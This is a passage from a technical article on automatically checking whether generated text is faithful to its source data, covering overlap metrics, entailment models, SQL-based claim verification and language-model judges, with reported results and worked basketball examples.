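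- **Recall against the table.** The text contains one of the two words in "Mike Conley", one of the two in "Memphis Grizzlies", and "24". This part is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3.
- **Weight.** By default, 1 − λ is the share of the table that the reference itself covers. Here that is (1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/2, so λ is also 1/2.

This gives *E*ᵣ = √(1 × 2/3) ≈ 0.82 and a final score of about 0.82. If the text had 42 instead of 24, the score would fall to about 0.55, because 42 is in neither the reference nor the table.

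PARENT is much less sensitive to a number that is in the table but belongs to someone else. If the table also lists Gasol's 18 points, the false sentence "Conley scored 18 points for Memphis" has the same single-word precision as the true one, 5/6, because 18 is now in the table. Longer runs of words would lower the false sentence's precision, but only because the reference contains "scored 24 points". If the reference didn't mention Conley's score, *w*(*g*) would not show whether the 18 belonged to Conley or Gasol.

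Dhingra and his co-authors tested PARENT on descriptions of 1,100 tables by 16 models. About 500 online workers chose the better of two texts. PARENT's correlation with the workers' ranking was 0.91 for four different kinds of system and 0.76 for 13 settings of one system. BLEU's correlations were 0.55 and 0.41. ROUGE, another common measure of overlap, had a correlation of −0.59 in the second comparison, so a developer who used it to choose a setting would tend to pick a worse one. Relation generation, using an extractor the researchers trained for the biographies, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.75.

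These correlations are for averages over many texts. For pairs of individual texts, PARENT correctly predicted which one a worker preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. The workers also considered style and informativeness, so the test didn't measure faithfulness alone. PARENT may help a developer choose between systems, but it doesn't identify which statements in a text are wrong, which an editor would need to know.

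### Testing entailment in both directions

A text is faithful if the record entails it, so a check for entailment comes closer to the definition of faithfulness. Researchers had already trained language models on pairs of sentences to decide whether the first (the *premise*) entails the second (the *hypothesis*), contradicts it or does neither. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) applied one of these models, a version of RoBERTa, to data-to-text output without training it further.

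The model accepts only text, so the data must become sentences first. The whole procedure is:

1. Turn each fact into a sentence with a template. A developer can write a template for each kind of fact or use a general one, "The [field] of [subject] is [value]".
2. To look for omissions, take the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Any fact that the text doesn't entail counts as omitted.
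3. To look for hallucinations, take all the facts together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. If the facts don't entail the text, the text contains a hallucination.

A test passes if the model gives entailment a higher probability than either contradiction or neutral. The check labels each text "OK", "omission", "hallucination", or both "omission" and "hallucination".

In Dušek and Kasner's example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gives a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the riverside location but only 0.04 that it entails "Blue Spice is a pub", so the text omits the pub. The probability that the facts entail the text is 0.11 because they don't mention children, so the text also contains unsupported information.

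The model classifies both failed tests as contradictions, with probabilities of 0.87 and 0.72, although a pub may well admit children. This doesn't affect the result, since anything other than entailment counts as a failure, but it means the method doesn't reliably separate contradicted statements from unsupported ones.

Dušek and Kasner measured accuracy mainly on E2E, a collection of short restaurant descriptions based on up to eight fields, using templates they wrote themselves. The recall and precision figures below are for finding texts with errors.

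| Texts | Standard of comparison | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the systems in the E2E competition | A script written for this dataset | 93.3% | 0.895 | 0.910 |
| Outputs of one system | Expert annotation | 97.8% | 0.947 | 0.837 |
| Descriptions written by people | Expert annotation | 70.0% | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The much lower accuracy on human writing suggests that the method depends on the plain, repetitive wording of the systems of that time. It also depends on the templates. With the general template, precision on the expert-annotated system outputs fell from 0.837 to 0.359, so most of the texts it flagged were correct.

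Accuracy was lower, at just over 75%, on WebNLG, a collection with more varied facts such as people's birthplaces. There, the method was compared with online workers' ratings. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements on each dataset and judged their method right in 42 on WebNLG and 45 on E2E, so its true accuracy is probably higher than measured. Its actual mistakes included rejecting "cheap" as a description of a price below £20.

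The omission test makes sense only if the text is supposed to mention everything in the data. For a game report, which must leave out most of the data, Dušek and Kasner recommend either using only the hallucination test or giving the method a list of the facts the system selected to include.

### Higher BLEU, lower entailment

Entailment and BLEU can move in opposite directions. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* shows this in an October 2026 experiment on 500 examples from ToTTo, a dataset in which the task is to describe a few highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table in one sentence. One of the models was LLaDA, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its prompt contained zero to ten demonstrations, each a table with its human-written description. The entailment score is the average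 probability that the input entails the model's description.

| Demonstrations | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 |

The demonstrations almost doubled BLEU, while entailment fell by about a third. Fine-tuning LLaDA on 5,000 examples gave the highest BLEU in the study, 24.15 with one demonstration, but an entailment score of only 0.355.

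One possible reason is that some of the human-written descriptions include facts missing from the input. One input gave only a year (2016), a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). The human description named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, while LLaDA named Maisie Williams. A model that sees such demonstrations can learn to name an actor when describing a film role, even when it has no way of knowing who played it. BLEU still rewards the output for the matching words around the name. Judged against the input, "Alma Jodorowsky" in the reference is unsupported too.

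The evidence is limited because the models were small enough to run on a laptop, with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, and people checked only 30 outputs per model, all generated with three demonstrations. They judged 47% of LLaDA's outputs faithful before fine-tuning and 27% after. Nobody checked by hand the outputs generated without demonstrations, so only the automatic score shows the fall in entailment from 0.781. Part of that fall could come from longer descriptions that make more claims.

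The entailment score, an average probability, is a poor estimate of the share of texts that are faithful. GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 0.518 without demonstrations, about the same as LLaDA with five. With three demonstrations GPT-2 scored 0.297, yet the annotators found none of its 30 outputs faithful. Unlike BLEU, the entailment score does at least depend on what is in the table.

### The 2021 test on basketball reports

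Long reports are harder to check by entailment than single sentences. A single error makes the whole text fail, so a report with one wrong number gets the same result as a report with twenty errors, and the result doesn't show where the errors are. The data are also too long for a model like RoBERTa, which can read only 512 tokens at a time.

One way to deal with length is to compare sentences. Li and colleagues describe a method that scores each sentence of a summary by how strongly any single source sentence entails it, using the highest score, and then averages the results. This works less well when a statement depends on several facts. For example, "Memphis beat Phoenix" follows from the two teams' final scores together but from neither alone.

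Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, found a way around both problems. Their checker was the most accurate automatic entry in the 2021 competition that Thomson and Reiter organised. It works in three steps:

1. Rules write out the game data as about 112 sentences. These include facts that the program has to calculate, such as who won the first half and by how much. For the Phoenix game, one sentence would be "The Phoenix Suns won the first half by 6 points (52–46)".
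2. For each sentence of the report, a second program selects the 40 fact sentences closest to it in meaning.
3. A version of RoBERTa reads these facts together with the report sentence and labels each word as correct or as one of the error types.

The third step required training. The competition supplied 60 reports with hand-marked errors, and Kasner and his co-authors added artificial errors to thousands of human-written reports by swapping names, changing days of the week and altering numbers. In development tests with the final settings, training on artificial errors alone gave a recall of only 0.17, while adding the hand-marked ones raised it to 0.61. Using this method in another field would probably require annotating real errors there first.

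The entry from Japan's National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) checked names and words with rules and used a classifier to predict what each number referred to. It was the only entry that also used the human-written report of the same game. The entry from Eurecom, a French research institute, extracted claims from the text and turned them into queries on the game data. It focused on numbers and on words with a direct counterpart in the data, such as "defeated".

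The organisers tested the entries on 30 new reports containing 622 errors. Each cell below gives recall, then precision, as Thomson and Reiter report them.

| Category | Kasner and colleagues | NIJL | Eurecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.750 / 0.846 | 0.358 / 0.974 | 0.000 / – |
| Number | 0.777 / 0.750 | 0.696 / 0.419 | 0.205 / 0.329 |
| Word | 0.514 / 0.483 | 0.350 / 0.301 | 0.014 / 0.095 |
| Context | 0.000 / – | 0.000 / – | 0.000 / – |
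| Not checkable | 0.000 / – | 0.000 / – | 0.000 / – |
| All errors | 0.691 / 0.756 | 0.523 / 0.494 | 0.080 / 0.311 |

The software part of the Laval entry, without its human annotator, was the only automatic entry to find any not-checkable errors.

The best checker clearly improved on relation generation, which had found fewer than 40% of the name and number errors in the earlier test. It still missed 31% of the 622 errors, or about 192 across 30 reports. An editor who corrected every error it flagged would therefore still publish about 6.4 errors per report, and Thomson and Reiter consider even one too many. The checker also raised about 140 false alarms, or between four and five per report.

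None of the automatic entries found a context error. The checker by Kasner and his co-authors missed them because it processes each sentence of the report separately, so it can't use the fact that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about the Grizzlies. They suggest giving the model the neighbouring sentences as well, which might also help it resolve pronouns such as "he". However, the 60 reports in the training data contained only 51 context errors to learn from.

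These results are five years old and come from a much smaller model than those available today. The texts were also unusually inaccurate, with about 21 errors each. In development, the checker generally flagged a larger share of the real errors when its artificial training data contained more errors, which suggests that it learns a typical error rate from that data. If so, it would probably raise too many false alarms on more accurate reports.

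The choice of facts to calculate also limits the method, and a bigger model would not fix this. Kasner and his co-authors chose the facts by reading 20 human-written reports and noting what the reporters often mentioned. If a report includes a less common calculation, such as the combined points of two players, the checker may have no sentence to compare it with.

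## Checking computed numbers by running queries on the data

A checker can read a sentence, turn each claim in it into a query or a short program, run that on the data and compare the result with the number in the text. The Eurecom entry in the 2021 competition worked roughly like this. Kasner and his co-authors instead calculated likely figures in advance.

Computed values can't be looked up, because no single field contains them. A difference depends on two fields, but a total or an average depends on every row it covers, so one missing row can change the result. A ranking also depends on rows that the generated sentence doesn't mention, such as those of other players.

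### From a sentence to a query

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) defines a numerical claim as a statement that a query *q*, run on a database *D*, gives the value *e* after rounding. The claim is correct if some acceptable rounding of *q*(*D*) equals *e*.

Take the sentence "Memphis outscored Phoenix 56–39 after half-time". A checker can proceed as follows:

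1. Isolate the claims. There are three: Memphis scored 56, Phoenix scored 39, and Memphis scored more.
2. Complete them with the entity, the measure and the period. The measure is points, and the game is the one in the report. "After half-time" includes any overtime, so final points minus half-time points is the right calculation. For "in the second half", it would be right only if there was no overtime.
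3. Write the query. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, it could be `SELECT team, final_points - halftime_points FROM game`.
4. Run it. The result is 56 for Memphis and 39 for Phoenix.
5. Compare. Points are whole numbers, so the checker should require an exact match. Both numbers match, and 56 > 39 confirms "outscored".

A false variant, "Memphis outscored Phoenix 59–42 after half-time", leads to the same query and result. Neither number matches the record, although Memphis did outscore Phoenix. The margin is 17 points in both versions, so a checker that tested only the margin would miss the error.

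The second step is often the hardest, because the sentence may lack information that appears elsewhere in the text. Jo and colleagues discuss an article about suspensions in American football that mentions four lifetime bans and adds that "one was for gambling". A query for lifetime bans for gambling returns 1, as claimed, but a query for all suspensions for gambling returns 5.

The AggChecker system generates thousands of candidate queries. If a query's result matches the claimed number, the system treats the match as evidence that this is the query the claim describes. This works best when most claims are correct, as in published articles. Some matches are coincidences, though. In the Phoenix record, 6 is both the Suns' half-time lead (52 − 46) and the difference between Conley's and Gasol's points (24 − 18). AggChecker was designed to help a human reader, who can correct its choice of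 query. In a user study, people checked texts about six times faster with it than with an ordinary SQL tool.

### Three models vote

Language models can now write the query directly. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses three models to check each claim, which guards against mistakes by any one of them. *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) adapts this method for 386 report-writing tasks based on 185 business tables. In its version, a language model first turns each numerical claim into a question, with the claimed number as the expected answer. Three coding models then independently write SQL queries and run them on the source tables. The claim counts as verified if at least two models agree within 1%. Presumably they must agree with the claimed number, since two models agreeing on a different number would be evidence against the claim.

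The score is the share of numerical claims that pass. A correct claim therefore lowers the score if the models can't find the right way to compute its number. Zhang and colleagues instead discard claims on which no two models agree, so their score leaves out some of the claims that are hardest to check.

Neither paper tests how often the vote is right about a single claim. Lin and Tang had six business analysts score 100 whole reports. The analysts' scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the automatic scores for "grounding", which averages numerical accuracy with coverage of the expected points. Zhang and colleagues also compared only averaged report scores. Such a correlation can be high even if many verdicts are wrong, because a vote that rejected one in five correct claims in every report could still rank the reports correctly. Lin and Tang's automatic scores were about 3.5 points lower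 than the analysts' on average. Lin and Tang suggest that the numerical check catches errors that people overlook, but rejecting correct claims would also lower the scores.

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for single claims from a similar method that uses one model at a time. Thirty models each checked about 1,000 claims by running SQL queries on databases with millions of records. The data supported a third of the claims, contradicted a third and could not settle the rest. The best model, GPT-5 mini, labelled 83% correctly. It recognised 95% of the contradicted claims, but 29% of the claims it labelled as contradicted were not contradicted. It also failed to recognise 22% of the claims that the data could not settle.

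Those errors had little to do with queries failing to run. About 93% of GPT-5 mini's queries ran, and the failed ones were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts. Newer models would probably do better, and a record of one game is much simpler than these databases, but a query that runs and returns a number may still be the wrong query.

### When the query doesn't match the sentence

In *Thucy*, Theologitis and Suciu (2025) check a claim, reported by news outlets, that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% from one summer to the next. Their checker, Thucy, counted three neighbourhoods as "downtown", also tried adding a fourth, and labelled the claim inaccurate. The original source had used a police district called sector M. Given that wording, Thucy found 105 incidents in the first summer and 67 in the second, a fall of 36.19%, and confirmed the claim. The neighbourhood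 field used in the first query was also blank in about half of the rows, which the researchers noticed because Thucy shows its queries along with its verdict.

Even a sentence with no vague place names may not specify how to calculate its number. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of an average rental price per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, but the average price divided by the average number of days is $6/4 = $1.50. Such choices can greatly change a result. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study of public debt that averaged growth within each country first, so a country with a single high-debt year counted as much as one with many. The study reported growth of −0.1% a year in high-debt countries. With corrected data and equal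 weight for every year, the figure was 2.2%.

Xu and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 204 requests that left this kind of choice open. When a model could compute both readings, it returned both in only 15–58% of cases. Results improved when the model first decided whether the wording left a choice open and then computed each reading separately. A checker could do the same and report a claim as ambiguous if it is true on one reading and false on the other.

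Units and denominators cause similar errors. Memphis scored 46 of the 98 points in the first half (46.9%) and 56 of the 95 after halftime (58.9%). Its share rose by 12 percentage points, or about 26%. A query that subtracts one percentage from the other returns 12, so a check based on it would wrongly accept the statement that the share "rose by 12%". Conley's 24 points were 24% of his team's total but only 12% of all the points in the game, so "a quarter of the points" is roughly right only if the denominator is the team's total.

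Written definitions reduce such mistakes. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retail database. With only the names and structure of the tables, the models answered 46–51% of them correctly. A short document raised this to about 68% by explaining, for example, how to calculate each measure and whether "region" meant the customer's or the shop's. The researchers work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, but other studies they cite also found gains.

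### When models share a misreading

A vote helps most when the models make different mistakes. If three models each get one claim in ten wrong, independently of one another, at least two will be wrong on 2.8% of claims (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). In practice, models' errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from three companies judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the researchers' formula, the three judges provided as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. The exact figure may be different for writing SQL. But when Xu and colleagues asked four models for the average rental price per day, all four computed the $2.00 version, and only one also gave the other version.

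Lin and Tang's method adds another source of shared error, because all three models work from the same question. If the question leaves out "after half-time", they may all return 102 for Memphis and reject the correct figure of 56. A false claim can also pass if the model that wrote the report misread the data in the same way as the models checking it.

Agreement between queries is weak evidence that they are correct, even when one model writes them all. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested how well various signals separated correct queries from incorrect ones, using eight queries that GPT-4o mini, an older model, wrote for each of 800 questions. Given one correct and one incorrect query, agreement between the queries' results favoured the correct one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checking whether a query ran and returned rows was no better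 than guessing. A second model that compared the query with the question reached up to 78%, and two such models from different companies reached 82% together. This suggests adding a step in which another model compares each query with the original sentence.

A stricter test compares the queries themselves instead of their results. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) has a model write two queries for the same question, then uses Lean, a proof checker, to prove that both would give the same answer on every possible database. This rules out coincidental agreement on one set of data, but both queries could still rest on the same misreading of the question.

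### How large a difference to allow

A checker needs some tolerance, because writers round numbers. Jo and colleagues accept rounding to any number of significant digits, while Lin and Tang accept any difference of up to 1%. The two rules can give opposite results:

| Statement | Correct value | Any rounding | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis scored 60 after half-time | 56 | Accepted | Rejected |
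| Memphis finished with 103 | 102 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Memphis scored 59 after half-time | 56 | Rejected | Rejected |

Neither rule suits a basketball score, where a reader expects the exact number. A percentage tolerance is especially loose for large numbers. If a checker applied the 1% rule to years, it would accept 2024 in place of 2014. Lin and Tang allow a difference of two percentage points when they compare a report's text with its charts, so a rate of 5% could be written as 3% and still pass.

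A checker that allows a small tolerance can also miss a change of direction. Theologitis and Suciu checked a statement by Seattle's city attorney that property crime and violent crime had fallen in 2024. Property crime had risen 0.7%, from 40,951 incidents to 41,220. A report that gave the second figure as 40,900 would be within 1% of the correct value but would show a fall instead of a rise. A checker should therefore test words such as "rose" and "more than" on the unrounded data, separately from the numbers.

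### Fixed rules for clinical trial tables

One way to avoid badly chosen calculations is to fix the calculations in advance and use a language model only to recognise what each number represents. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) does this with PROVE, a system that checks the tables in clinical trial reports. Because different trials may use different labels for the same quantity, a model matches each label to a list of known concepts, and ordinary programs then apply the rules for those concepts. For example, if a table gives *n* patients out of *N* and a percentage, the program recalculates 100*n*/*N*. Other rules test whether a subgroup is larger than the group that contains it, or whether related tables give different counts.

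The researchers generated ten sets of tables for an imaginary lung cancer trial and planted 15 errors in a copy of each. PROVE found every error and raised no false alarms when the labels matched its own vocabulary, even without a language model. The researchers then reworded some of the labels and compared four ways of matching them. Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one set, spending between 15 minutes and an hour. The figures below are averages over the sets, and an error counts as found if any rule flagged the altered number.

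| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.527 | 0.986 |
| Similar spelling | 0.588 | 0.988 |
| Similar meaning, measured by a small embedding model | 0.527 | 0.986 |
| Language model (ChatGPT 5.2) | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Biostatisticians | 0.467 | 0.526 |

With the language model, PROVE missed only one error. All four automatic versions used the same numerical rules, so the improvement came entirely from better label recognition. The comparison with people is less informative, because the reviewers had little time and a full quality check would normally include reprogramming the results independently.

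PROVE's task is also much narrower than checking free text. The researchers planted only the kinds of errors that its rules cover, so the recall of 0.993 doesn't show how many of the errors in real trial reports it would find. Many of its rules test whether numbers are consistent with one another, and those rules would miss a programming mistake that changed a count, its percentage and every related table in the same way. And because PROVE works on tables, a person or another model would still have to isolate each claim in a written report and match it to one of the known calculations.

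## Using a language model to find the errors

A language model can read the data and the text together and list the errors, as a human annotator does, without isolating each claim and matching it to a calculation. It needs no training on hand-marked reports, and it can look for misleading wording as well as wrong numbers. Researchers call a model that checks or scores texts a *judge*.

### The prompt and the answer

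The model receives the data, the text, a list of error categories and guidelines for applying them. It returns a list of *spans*, or stretches of text, each with a category and a reason. For the Phoenix game, a short prompt could look like this:

```
List the errors in the report. Judge it only against the data.

Errors fall into three numbered categories. A statement is contradictory (0) if the data show that it is false, not checkable (1) if the data neither confirm nor refute it, and misleading (2) if it is true but the context suggests something false.

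The language model should copy the wrong words exactly as they appear in the report. It should accept ordinary rounding and not mark opinions or omissions. For each error, it should give "reason", "text" and "type", in that order, as JSON. If there are no errors, it should return an empty list.

Data
Memphis Grizzlies (visitors): half-time 46, final 102, season 5-0.
  Mike Conley 24 points, Marc Gasol 18.
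Phoenix Suns (home): half-time 52, final 91, season 3-2.
  Isaiah Thomas 15 points.

Report
Memphis beat Phoenix 102-91 on Monday. The Grizzlies led 52-46 at
half-time. Marc Gasol led them with 18 points, and Isaiah Thomas
added 15.
```

JSON is a format that programs can read easily. Laid out as a table, a correct answer would be:

| Reason | Text | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The data give no day for the game | "on Monday" | 1 |
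| Phoenix led 52–46 at half-time | "The Grizzlies led 52-46 at half-time" | 0 |
| Conley scored 24, more than Gasol | "Marc Gasol led them" | 0 |
| Thomas played for Phoenix, not Memphis | "Isaiah Thomas added 15" | 2 |

Software then searches the report for the copied words to locate each error. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes ways this step can fail. If the model copies only "led", the search finds two matches and can't determine which one is the error. Models also tend to correct a text while copying it. If the model wrote "The Suns led 52-46 at half-time" in the text field, it would have detected the error, but the search would find no such sentence in the report.

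Alternatively, the model can copy the whole report and put tags around the errors. It can also give the character positions of the errors, but models count characters poorly. In tests on four other tasks, including finding translation errors, Semin and colleagues found tagging the most robust method, though it takes longer because the model has to write out the whole text. They also developed a version of the search method in which software restricts the model's choice of words so it can only copy passages that occur in the text.

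### Six models and 45 crowdworkers

*LLMs as Span Annotators* compares models with people on 1,200 short texts that four language models wrote from weather data, phone specifications and football results. The researchers downloaded new data, so the models acting as judges were unlikely to have seen it in training. Of the 230 online crowdworkers who were given a qualification test, 50 passed and 45 took the job. The workers and the models followed the same guidelines and used six categories: the three in the prompt above, plus "incoherent", "repetitive" and "other".

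The main score measures how far the model's spans overlap with a crowdworker's. Let *M* be the model's list of spans and *H* the human's, let |*m*| be the length of a span in characters, and let |*m* ∩ *h*| be the number of characters that two matching spans share. Then

precision = (1/|*M*|) Σ |*m* ∩ *h*| / |*m*|, summed over the model's spans,

recall = (1/|*H*|) Σ |*m* ∩ *h*| / |*h*|, summed over the human's spans,

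and F1 is their harmonic mean. The strict version counts an overlap only if the categories also match.

Suppose a person marks "on Monday" (9 characters) as not checkable and "Isaiah Thomas added 15" (22 characters) as misleading. A model marks "Monday" (6 characters) as not checkable and "Isaiah Thomas" (13 characters) as contradictory. Ignoring categories, precision is 1, recall is (6/9 + 13/22)/2 ≈ 0.63, and F1 is about 0.77. The strict version requires categories to match, so the second pair doesn't count. Precision falls to 1/2, recall to 1/3, and F1 to 0.4, even though the model marked part of both errors.

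The second score, gamma (γ), allows for chance and for spans that lie close together without overlapping. It pairs spans from the two lists to minimise their total disagreement in position and category. Then γ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no better than chance. Gamma is undefined when either list is empty, and the crowdworkers found no errors in 29% of the texts. The last column below therefore gives the share of texts in which each model marked no errors.

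| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, ignoring categories | γ | Texts left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 5% |
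| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 marked errors in nearly every text. The top three models in the table agreed with a crowdworker about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even the researchers, who wrote the guidelines, reached an average F1 of only 0.44 and a γ of 0.40 when seven of them marked the same 12 texts.

Detailed guidelines helped the models find errors. When the researchers removed the examples and hints and left only the list of categories, F1 on a separate set of 84 texts fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models also marked more errors per text, rising from 2.4 to 3.4 for Llama and from 1.0 to 1.6 for DeepSeek. Asking Llama to think step by step halved its F1, because its reasoning often led it to leave real errors unmarked. Adding five fully marked texts to the prompt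 helped Llama but made DeepSeek worse.

Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $10.50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 for o3-mini. A crowdworker took about two minutes per text, while o3-mini took 22 seconds.

### Why low agreement doesn't mean worse judges

The F1 of 0.33 measures agreement with one crowdworker, who also makes mistakes, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the models' marks are wrong. The researchers themselves therefore examined 108 of the models' marks, without knowing which model had made them, and later 108 of the crowdworkers' marks.

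| Marks by | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 52 | 14 | 13 | 26 | 3 |
| Crowdworkers | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |

The two groups were about equally accurate but often marked different things. Across this task and another on propaganda, only 51% of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with anything a person had marked, and only 24% overlapped with a mark of the same category.

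Two equally good annotators can disagree this much. Suppose a set of texts contains ten real errors, and each annotator independently finds six of them and also makes six false marks. On average, both annotators find 6 × 6/10 = 3.6 of the same real errors. If their false marks never coincide, only 3.6 of each annotator's 12 marks, or 30%, match the other's. The score falls further when they assign different categories to an error or mark spans of different lengths.

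The average also combines two groups of models with very different results. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Of their 54 marks, 33 were correct and only two were plainly incorrect. The other three models made 19 correct marks and 24 plainly incorrect ones. The samples are small, and the researchers drew the same number of marks from each category, so rare categories count for more than they would in ordinary use. The analysis also covered only what the annotators had marked, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

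Some of the models' mistakes came from gaps in the guidelines, such as marking rounded numbers as misleading or calling a contradiction "incoherent". Others came from misreading the data, as when a model said that existing wind measurements were missing. The reasons the models gave were no more reliable than their marks, and the researchers judged 53 of the 108 reasons to be correct. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models correctly explained about two thirds of roughly 300 known problems in generated texts, even when they had a correct answer to compare against. An editor should use a reason to find the relevant data and then check the data.

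All six models are now old, but newer ones also disagree about individual errors. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark errors in texts based on five kinds of data, including weather forecasts and ice hockey results. Three researchers marked a sample of 240 texts by hand. Agreement rose steeply when errors were averaged over more text:

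| Level | Two models (correlation) | Three researchers (Krippendorff's α) |
|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Number of errors in a text | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Average number of errors per system | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Krippendorff's α is another measure of agreement corrected for chance, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The researchers' α on which words were misleading was only 0.02.

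A judge can therefore rank systems well even if many of its individual marks are doubtful, but its error counts are less trustworthy. In the 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 452 errors and Gemini marked 566. In the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 classified 20 statements as not checkable and seven as misleading, while Gemini classified one as not checkable and 57 as misleading. These counts would lead to different conclusions about whether a system mostly invents facts or mostly distorts them, depending on the judge.

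Locating errors exactly also remains difficult when there is no data to compare the text against. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), GPT-5.4 achieved a word-level F1 of only 52% when looking for realistic errors planted in news text.

### A judge that exaggerates the effect

Averaging removes a judge's mistakes only if they affect everything being compared equally, and Kochelka and colleagues found a judge whose mistakes did not. They had nine open-weight models write sentences from sets of one to nine *triples*, which are facts in the form subject, relation, object. The factual triples came from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia articles. For counterfactual versions, the researchers swapped in other real names and values of the same type, and for fictional versions they used invented ones. Each model produced 11,388 texts across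 four languages, too many to score by hand.

The researchers themselves scored 540 texts for faithfulness, from 1 to 5, and used the scores to improve the judge's prompt. They then scored another 108 texts, the *held-out* sample, which they did not use to improve the prompt. The table compares five judges with the human scores. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

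| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 texts | Weighted kappa, held-out | Same score as the human, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The researchers had developed the prompt using DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's drop on the held-out texts suggests that they fitted the prompt too closely to the first sample. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people on both samples, though only slightly better than the next model on the second. It was too expensive to use on the full set, so the researchers used Kimi K3 as the main judge.

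The small penalty for counterfactual inputs mentioned earlier, 0.049 points, came from Kimi's scores. DeepSeek's scores for the same texts gave a penalty of 0.177 points. With DeepSeek alone, the researchers could have concluded that models have clear trouble reporting facts that contradict what they learned in training. They would have had no warning from the first sample, where 81% of DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human score.

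Overall agreement can't reveal such a bias, because it doesn't depend on which texts a judge scores too high and which too low. Suppose two judges each score 100 factual and 100 counterfactual texts, and each is one point off the human score on 20 texts in each group. In both groups, the first judge scores ten of the 20 too high and the other ten too low. The second scores the 20 factual texts too high and the 20 counterfactual ones too low. Both match the human score on 80% of the texts and are one point off on the rest, but the second judge adds 0.4 points to the difference between the groups' average scores.

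Kimi was also biased. On the 648 texts with human scores, its scores were higher than the researchers' by 0.35 points for factual inputs, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference between the factual and counterfactual figures, 0.19, is almost four times the penalty in Kimi's scores. One can't simply subtract it from the penalty, because the researchers deliberately included many poor texts in their samples. But the true penalty could be zero, and Kochelka and colleagues conclude that they can't cleanly separate it from the judge's bias.

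The cause of the bias isn't clear. Judges may mark down statements they classify as false, despite instructions to go only by the triples, but the evidence for this is weak. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to classify the sentences, it classified 45% of the counterfactual ones as factual, and it scored the sentences it classified as counterfactual only slightly lower than the rest. Telling DeepSeek which inputs were counterfactual raised its scores for those texts by 0.25 points, but its overall agreement with people fell.

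### Testing a judge before relying on it

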